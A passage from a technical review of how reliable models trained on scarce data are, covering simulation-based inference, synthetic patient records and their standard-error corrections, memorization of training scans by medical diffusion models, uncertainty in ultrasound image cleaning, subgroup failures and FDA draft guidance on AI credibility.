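A newer approach replaces the designed prior with pretraining on other datasets. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues, 2025) uses TabPFN, a network pretrained on many artificial tables of data. Given a table of the simulations and the real observation, TabPFN predicts the first parameter without further training, then the second parameter given the first, and so on.

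With 100 simulations, Vetter and colleagues' TabPFN-based method was substantially more accurate than standard methods on most test problems, and they report that its posteriors were well calibrated. With 1,000 or 10,000 simulations, some standard methods did better on some problems. TabPFN works best with at most about 10,000 simulations, so for larger sets the method keeps only the simulations closest to the observation.

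When the simulations don't determine the answer, TabPFN relies on patterns it learned from artificial tables. These patterns need not match the parameter prior, so good calibration on the test problems may not carry over to a very different simulator.

*Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Pickens, Gohel and Satya, 2026) uses TabPFN only to summarize the observations and trains a separate network to produce the posterior. The summaries often preserved information about each parameter separately, but could lose how the parameters depend on one another. Suppose the data show that two parameters add up to 1 but reveal little about either alone. Each parameter's interval could have perfect coverage while the joint posterior included many impossible combinations.

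### What coverage tests can miss

When a simulator takes a lot of compute to run, few simulations are available for training and testing. Conformal calibration can correct the size of the posterior regions, but it estimates the correction from a finite set of simulations. *A Three-Way Testing Framework for Quantifying Epistemic Calibration Uncertainty in SBI* (Cabezas, Rodrigues and Izbicki, 2026) proposes a hypothesis test to assess how uncertain that correction is and how many calibration simulations it needs.

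Whether a learned posterior is overconfident can also depend on how we express a parameter. If θ has a standard normal posterior, its smallest 95% region runs from about −1.95 to 1.95, which corresponds to values of exp(θ) from 0.14 to 7.02. But Delaunoy shows that the smallest 95% region for exp(θ) itself runs from 0.03 to 5.23. The two regions include different values, so a learned posterior can be conservative for θ and overconfident for exp(θ). Delaunoy advises choosing a scale on which experts would regard a flat distribution as uncertain.

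All these tests use simulated observations, so they cannot show whether the simulator is wrong. A posterior learned from an epidemic simulator that leaves out travel between towns could pass every coverage test and still give the wrong infection rate for a real outbreak. One check is to draw parameters from the learned posterior, run the simulator with them, and compare the results with the real observation. If none of the simulated outbreaks looks like the real one, either the posterior or the simulator is wrong.

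## Can models trained on few patients be relied on in medicine?

Hospitals can't produce more patients to train a model, the way cosmologists can rerun a simulator for more examples. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 100 patients in a country of ten million. Trials of common diseases often stay small too. In *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*, El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that about a quarter of clinical trials stop early, most often because they recruit too few patients. They also cite estimates that 20% to 50% of adult cancer trials fail to finish or to reach their recruitment target. Privacy rules also prevent hospitals from pooling the records they have.

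Medical researchers use generative models mainly to produce synthetic patients and to reconstruct or clean images of real ones. Synthetic patients are records or scans that belong to no real person, which others can analyse when real data is private or scarce. When a model reconstructs or cleans an image, it fills in what the measurement left unclear. Errors in synthetic patients can lead a study to a false conclusion, and errors in a reconstructed or cleaned image can show a structure that the patient doesn't have.

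### Ten thousand patients from two hundred

Suppose a hospital has blood pressure readings from 200 patients, with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. Their average has a standard error of 15/√200, or 1.06. The hospital trains a generator on these readings and publishes 10,000 synthetic patients. An analyst who treats them as real calculates a standard error of 15/√10,000, or 0.15. But the generator reproduces the error in its training data, like the fitted normal distribution in the physics example, so the true standard error is √(1.06² + 0.15²), or 1.07. The analyst's 95% interval contains the true average only about 22% of the time.

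With n real and m synthetic records, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of

√(1 + m/n),

which is 7.1 in this example. Multiplying by this factor corrects it, as Raab and colleagues proposed in 2016. The correction matters even when the synthetic dataset is no larger than the real one. The factor is then √2, and without it a 95% interval has a coverage of 83%, so a test that should give 5% false positives gives 17%.

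This calculation assumes a simple model that fits the data as well as possible. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) tested whether the correction also works for neural networks. They simulated patients with five variables, including age, therapy and death, and drew 200 datasets at each of five sizes from 50 to 5,000 patients. They trained several generators on each dataset and used each generator to produce a synthetic dataset of the same size.

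In a test of the average age, every generator produced too many false positives with ordinary standard errors. The correction lowered the false-positive rate to about 5% for generators built from conventional statistical models, but not for neural networks. One of the neural networks was CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables. Its ordinary standard error for the average age was 46% too small with 50 patients and 79% too small with 5,000.

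The neural networks did worse because their errors shrank too slowly as the number of patients, n, grew. A network learns to fit the data well overall, but regularization leaves errors in particular quantities, such as an average, and these errors vary from one training run to the next. For the share of patients receiving therapy, CTGAN's error fell only as n^(−0.19), so quadrupling the number of patients reduced it by 23% instead of the 50% assumed in the standard formulas. The intervals can therefore be far too narrow even if the estimates are right on average.

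Decruyenaere and colleagues also treated a census of 45,222 adults as a whole population. They repeatedly sampled 5,000 people, made 5,000 synthetic ones, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the population's true values.

| Data analysed | Average age, ordinary interval | Average age, corrected | Effect of age on income, ordinary interval | Effect of age on income, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
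| Real sample | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Statistical generator | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN, default settings | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

For average age, the statistical generator's results matched the formula almost exactly. CTGAN's ordinary standard error was about a sixteenth of the correct size, so multiplying it by √2 still left it far too small. Decruyenaere and colleagues advise using a conventional statistical generator when the aim is to estimate or test something. They did not test diffusion or language models but expect the same problem, because those models are also trained for overall fit.

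The review *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* found only 29 studies that used statistical tests to check whether synthetic data preserved the relationships in the real data.

### Combining several synthetic datasets

Publishing synthetic records is an older idea than deep learning. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) traces it to a 1993 proposal by the statistician Donald Rubin and to rules that Raghunathan and colleagues derived in 2003 for combining results from several synthetic datasets. In the Bayesian version, as Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) explain in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, each dataset is generated with model parameters newly drawn from their posterior distribution. The differences between the datasets therefore reflect the uncertainty about the model.

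El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, used a simpler rule. An analyst runs the same analysis on each of K synthetic datasets and averages the estimates. If v̄ is the average of the K ordinary variances, the variance of the combined estimate is

T = v̄(m/n + 1/K),

where m is the size of each synthetic dataset. For an average, v̄ is about σ²/m, so T is about σ²/n + σ²/(Km). The first term is the error inherited from the real patients, and the second is the sampling noise. In the blood pressure example, one synthetic dataset of 200 gives a standard error of 1.50. Ten give 1.11, which is close to the 1.06 of the real data.

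El Emam and colleagues tried the rule on three health datasets, using training sets of 903 to 2,625 people. One generator, sequential synthesis, used decision trees to produce the variables one at a time. Intervals combined from at least ten of its datasets had the right coverage, while intervals from a single uncorrected dataset were misleading. Making each dataset larger than the original helped only slightly, as the formula predicts. A GAN did considerably worse. The rule accounts for the size of the training set but not for a poor fit, and ten datasets from one poorly fitted GAN all contain its errors.

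To capture some of those errors, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (*Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, 2023) trained 20 CTGANs on the same real data from different random starts. They generated a dataset with each, trained a predictor on each dataset, and averaged the predictions. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it. On records of Covid-19 patients from Mexico, a predictor trained on one synthetic dataset had an AUC of 0.869 on real patients. Averaging five predictors raised this to 0.926, and averaging all 20 raised it to 0.942. Training one predictor on all 20 datasets pooled together gave only 0.895, so publishers of synthetic data need to keep the datasets separate.

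A predictor trained on the real records had an AUC of 0.928. The ensemble's higher AUC doesn't mean that synthetic records are better than real ones, because averaging 20 predictors improves predictions by itself.

Testing a predictor on synthetic patients can also misrepresent its accuracy. For prostate cancer records, a predictor trained and tested on data from the same generator had an AUC of 0.877. Its AUC was 0.769 on data from the other generators and 0.711 on real patients. For Covid-19 records, however, both kinds of synthetic test made the predictor look worse than it was.

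Like other deep ensembles, the 20 generators do not capture the variation between training sets or any error they all share. Each additional synthetic dataset also reveals a little more about the real patients.

### Correcting the generator for one question

Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024) propose a correction for neural networks in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*. To correct an average, they generate a very large sample, such as a million records, to find the model's average, then add the difference between the real average and the model's to every synthetic value. If the real patients have an average age of 62 and the model's average is 60.5, every synthetic patient becomes 1.5 years older. A similar shift corrects the estimated effect of a treatment. The analyst still has to multiply the standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic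 patients and n is the number of real ones.

In simulations, this brought the coverage of intervals for an average close to 95% at all sample sizes from 50 to 5,000 patients. For a treatment effect, it fully corrected the intervals from one type of network but left CTGAN's somewhat overconfident.

They also tested it on a large trial of aspirin after a stroke, treating its 19,285 complete records as the population. Each time, they sampled 500 patients, generated 500 synthetic ones, and estimated how much aspirin changed the risk of death. The true difference was −0.9 percentage points. Seven of the first 15 intervals from ordinary synthetic data excluded this value, although their standard errors already included the factor of √2. All 15 intervals from the shifted data contained it. Fifteen intervals measure coverage only roughly, but seven misses would be very unlikely if the true coverage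 were 95%.

The method requires the hospital to know which analyses others will run. A dataset corrected for average age may still be wrong about everything else. Decruyenaere and colleagues leave correcting for several quantities at once to future work. If only a few analyses matter, the hospital could run them on the real records and publish the results.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes using earlier studies with both real and synthetic data to learn how large the synthetic data's errors are. This can give valid intervals however wrong the synthetic data are, if the new study is exchangeable with the earlier ones. But researchers studying a rare disease are unlikely to have many comparable studies.

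### Replacing patients who never enrolled

El Kababji and colleagues tested whether synthetic patients could make up for low recruitment in clinical trials. They took nine completed breast cancer trials with 50 to 7,576 participants, removed the last 10% to 50% of recruits, and trained generators on the rest. They then restored each trial to its original size with synthetic patients and repeated the published analysis, combining the results from ten versions of each trial. With up to 40% of patients removed, sequential synthesis led to the same conclusion as the published analysis in 88% to 100% of comparisons, while resampling the remaining patients did so in 78% to 89%.

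El Kababji and colleagues conclude that adding generated patients could be an alternative to drawing conclusions from an underpowered study, though they ask for further studies to confirm it. But even when the result agrees with the published conclusion, the stated uncertainty may be wrong. Suppose a trial has 60 real patients and adds 40 from a model that has learned their average. If σ is the standard deviation, the combined average has a variance of σ²/60 + 0.4²σ²/40, or 0.0207σ². An analyst who counts 100 patients would calculate 0.01σ². The standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.44, and a 95% interval would contain the true average only about 83% of the time. For estimating the average, the equivalent sample size is still at most 60.

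The method also relies on early recruits resembling later ones. El Kababji and colleagues found no steady change in the treatment effect during recruitment in the trials where they could test for it. Researchers can't check this in a trial that is struggling to recruit, because they have no later patients to compare with the early ones.

### Synthetic scans of real patients

Hospitals hope to share synthetic scans freely because the scans belong to no real patient, but copied scans defeat that purpose. In *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023) found that diffusion models trained on heart and knee scans reproduced some of those scans. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) studied four collections in a larger study, *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*. They generated as many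 scans as each training set contained. The ranges below come from two diffusion models, except for the X-rays, where they used one.

| Type of scan | Training scans | Training scans copied | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT of coronary arteries | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| MRI of knees | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| MRI of brains | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

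The model that copied most from the coronary scans generated 242 scans, of which about 222 were copies of just 106 training scans. This copying compromised privacy, and anyone who used the generated scans as 242 new cases would have had far less variety than expected.

Dar and colleagues looked for copies by training a network to give similar codes to a scan and to rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of it. They counted a training scan as copied if its similarity to the closest generated scan exceeded a threshold, set so that only 5% of training scans had an equally similar match among real scans held out of training. Compared with one person's judgement of 100 pairs for each model, the method found 81% to 100% of the copies and correctly classed 86% to 95% of the other scans as not copied. Two experts then graded some of the detected copies and agreed that 24 of 25 coronary scans were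 copies, many exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast. Most of the X-ray copies differed in small details, such as a missing vessel or wire.

When the model saw each X-ray the same number of times regardless of dataset size, more training data lowered each patient's risk of having a scan copied but exposed more patients in total. The model copied about 2,700 of 5,000 X-rays, 3,300 of 10,000 and 3,500 of 20,000. With a fixed number of training steps, it saw each of the 20,000 X-rays less often and copied only 5.7% of them, which fits the earlier finding that copying takes time.

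Training on randomly flipped and rotated scans reduced the share of X-rays copied from 33% to 5.6%. For the coronary scans, the share fell only from 41% to 36% with the model that radiologists rated best. This augmentation also made some generated scans less realistic. A GAN trained on the X-rays made no real copies, but the radiologists preferred the diffusion model's images. FID was not useful for detecting copying, since it fluctuated during training while the number of copies rose.

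### Cleaning an ultrasound image

When a model cleans a patient's image, doctors need to know which parts of the result to trust. *IRSDE-Despeckle* (Chen, Wu and Luke, 2026) studied this for ultrasound, where interference between sound waves covers the image with a grainy pattern called speckle. No speckle-free ultrasound exists to train on, so the researchers used MRI scans as clean targets and simulated what an ultrasound probe would have recorded from each. They trained a diffusion model on about 8,000 of these pairs to recover the clean image from the speckled one.

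The model sometimes added false edges or shadow-like structures. To test whether disagreement between models could reveal these errors, researchers divided the training data into five parts and trained five models, each leaving out a different part. Across 400 simulated test images from an MRI collection that the models had not seen, the variance between the five outputs had a correlation of 0.60 with the squared error.

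This is useful but misses many errors. A correlation of 0.60 means that disagreement accounts for 36% of the variation in error between images. If both quantities followed normal distributions, a radiologist who checked the 10% of images with the most disagreement would find only about 39% of the images with the largest errors (the worst 10%). The correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size, and neither do FLARE's filtering tests.

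Averaging the models' outputs removes the variance between them but leaves the error they share, so we can use it to estimate the shared error. Averaging the five outputs raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of accuracy, from 20.95 decibels for a single model to 23.03, which means about 38% less squared error. If the single model was typical of the five, roughly 60% of the error was therefore common to all of them, and comparing them would not reveal it. The sampler also adds random noise, so unless the five models used the same noise, some of their disagreement came from the noise and was not epistemic.

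Chen and colleagues suggest that such estimates could support clinical interpretation, but they measured the correlation on simulated images. On real ultrasound images of breast lesions, they could only judge the results by eye and by measures such as contrast, because there is no correct speckle-free image to compare them with. An image could score well on contrast even if a clean edge were in the wrong place.

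### The patients a model has seen least

A model can be adequate on average and still fail for a small group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training patients have a rare form of a disease, and one patient in ten has complications. The standard error of the complication rate is about 0.9 percentage points for all 1,000 patients but 6.7 points for the 20 with the rare form. A generator that left out the rare form would differ from the training data by a total variation distance of only 0.02, which could easily be too small to show up in an overall score.

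GANs tend to drop small groups in this way. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* adds that other models can blend distinct groups, and that diffusion models are not guaranteed to cover small ones. It recommends calculating precision and recall separately for each group. Generating more synthetic patients with the rare form balances the group sizes, but the information still comes from 20 people.

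Van Breugel and colleagues tested how accurate predictors trained on synthetic data were for minority groups in the Covid-19 records, which they defined by the less common values of each variable. A predictor trained on one synthetic dataset had about the same overall accuracy as one trained on the real records, but it was less accurate for most minority groups. The average of 20 predictors trained on different synthetic datasets was consistently more accurate for these groups than the predictor trained on real records. They attribute this to a regularizing effect of the varied synthetic datasets, which kept the predictors from fitting the few real cases too closely. The experiment covers one dataset and one type of generator, so the same gain may not appear with others.

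The ultrasound study measured a similar problem across equipment rather than patient groups. Its models were trained only on images from one simulated probe. Accuracy hardly changed with a similar probe, but the squared error roughly doubled with a curved one and was about 2.4 times as large with a third type. In a clinic that mostly used the kind of probe used in training, the average error would hide these larger errors.

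Patients in small groups may also have less privacy. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* cites work on attacks that try to tell whether a particular person was in the training set. These attacks succeed most often where the generator has overfitted, which happens disproportionately in underrepresented groups. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the output, reduces this risk but makes the synthetic data less accurate. Accuracy will probably fall most for small groups, because one person affects the average of a group of 20 far more than that of a group of 1,000.

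### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025), covers the use of AI as evidence for those decisions. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), one of the FDA's main concerns is variability in training datasets. The draft proposes a seven-step process for establishing whether a model's output is credible for a specific "context of use". The steps include defining the question and the model's role, assessing the risk, testing the model according to a plan, and deciding whether it is adequate for that role. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

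Whether a generator is credible therefore depends on how it is used. To test its software with synthetic patients, a company would need little evidence that the generator is reliable, but it would need much more to use them in place of a control group. The guidance covers drugs and biological products, so software that cleans scans for diagnosis would normally come under the FDA's separate rules for medical devices.

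The guidance was still a draft in February 2026, when Davies (2026) described it in *The FDA* as a move towards more explicit expectations. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have also issued joint principles for AI in drug development. According to JD Supra's *Model Behavior*, under these principles drugs still have to meet the usual requirements for quality, efficacy and safety, and AI should not weaken patient protections.

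### Checks before relying on a model

A learning curve shows whether more patients would help. The user sets aside a fixed group of patients, trains the model on several random subsets of, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 others, and plots the error against the number of patients. If the error is still falling at 400, the model needs more data. If the curve is flat, the model may have enough data, or it may be unable to use more. In the 2024 simulations by Decruyenaere and colleagues, CTGAN's error for the average age hardly fell between 50 and 5,000 patients, although the error of the real samples fell as expected. A learning curve from one hospital also doesn't show how well the model would work for patients elsewhere.

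A user can check how much a result depends on which patients were in the training set by dividing the patients into two halves, training a model on each, and running the same analysis on both. All scans of one person have to go in the same half, since otherwise the models would look too similar. If the error shrinks as 1/√n, the difference between the halves is typically about twice the standard error of the result from a model trained on all the patients. For example, averages that differ by 3 mmHg suggest a standard error of about 1.5 mmHg, though a single pair of models gives only a rough estimate. The comparison misses errors that both models share, and halving a small dataset may make the models copy their training data.

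A search for copies compares each generated scan with the training scans and with an equal number of scans held out of training, as Dar and colleagues did. If a perfect search of 1,000 generated scans finds no copies, it shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the model's scans are copies. A hospital that then published 100,000 scans could still release up to 300 copies. Real detectors also miss some copies. Even if no scan is a copy, an attacker may be able to tell that someone was in the training set.

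For reconstructed images, the user can check how often the stated intervals contain the true values for held-out patients. If this coverage differs from the stated level, conformal calibration can adjust the intervals. With 100 patients, a measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. For synthetic records, coverage has to be measured across whole studies, so one small dataset is not enough. The user could repeat the procedure on samples from a large dataset about a similar disease, as Decruyenaere and colleagues did with the stroke trial. In either case, good coverage may not carry over to a different scanner or hospital.

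Repeating these checks for each subgroup can reveal failures that the average hides, but the groups that most need checking have the fewest patients. If intervals contain the true value for nine of the ten patients in a group, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 56% to 99.7%. With 20 groups and a 5% significance level, on average one will appear to fail by chance. The checks are also limited to recorded groups, so they could miss a model that fails for everyone with an undiagnosed second illness.
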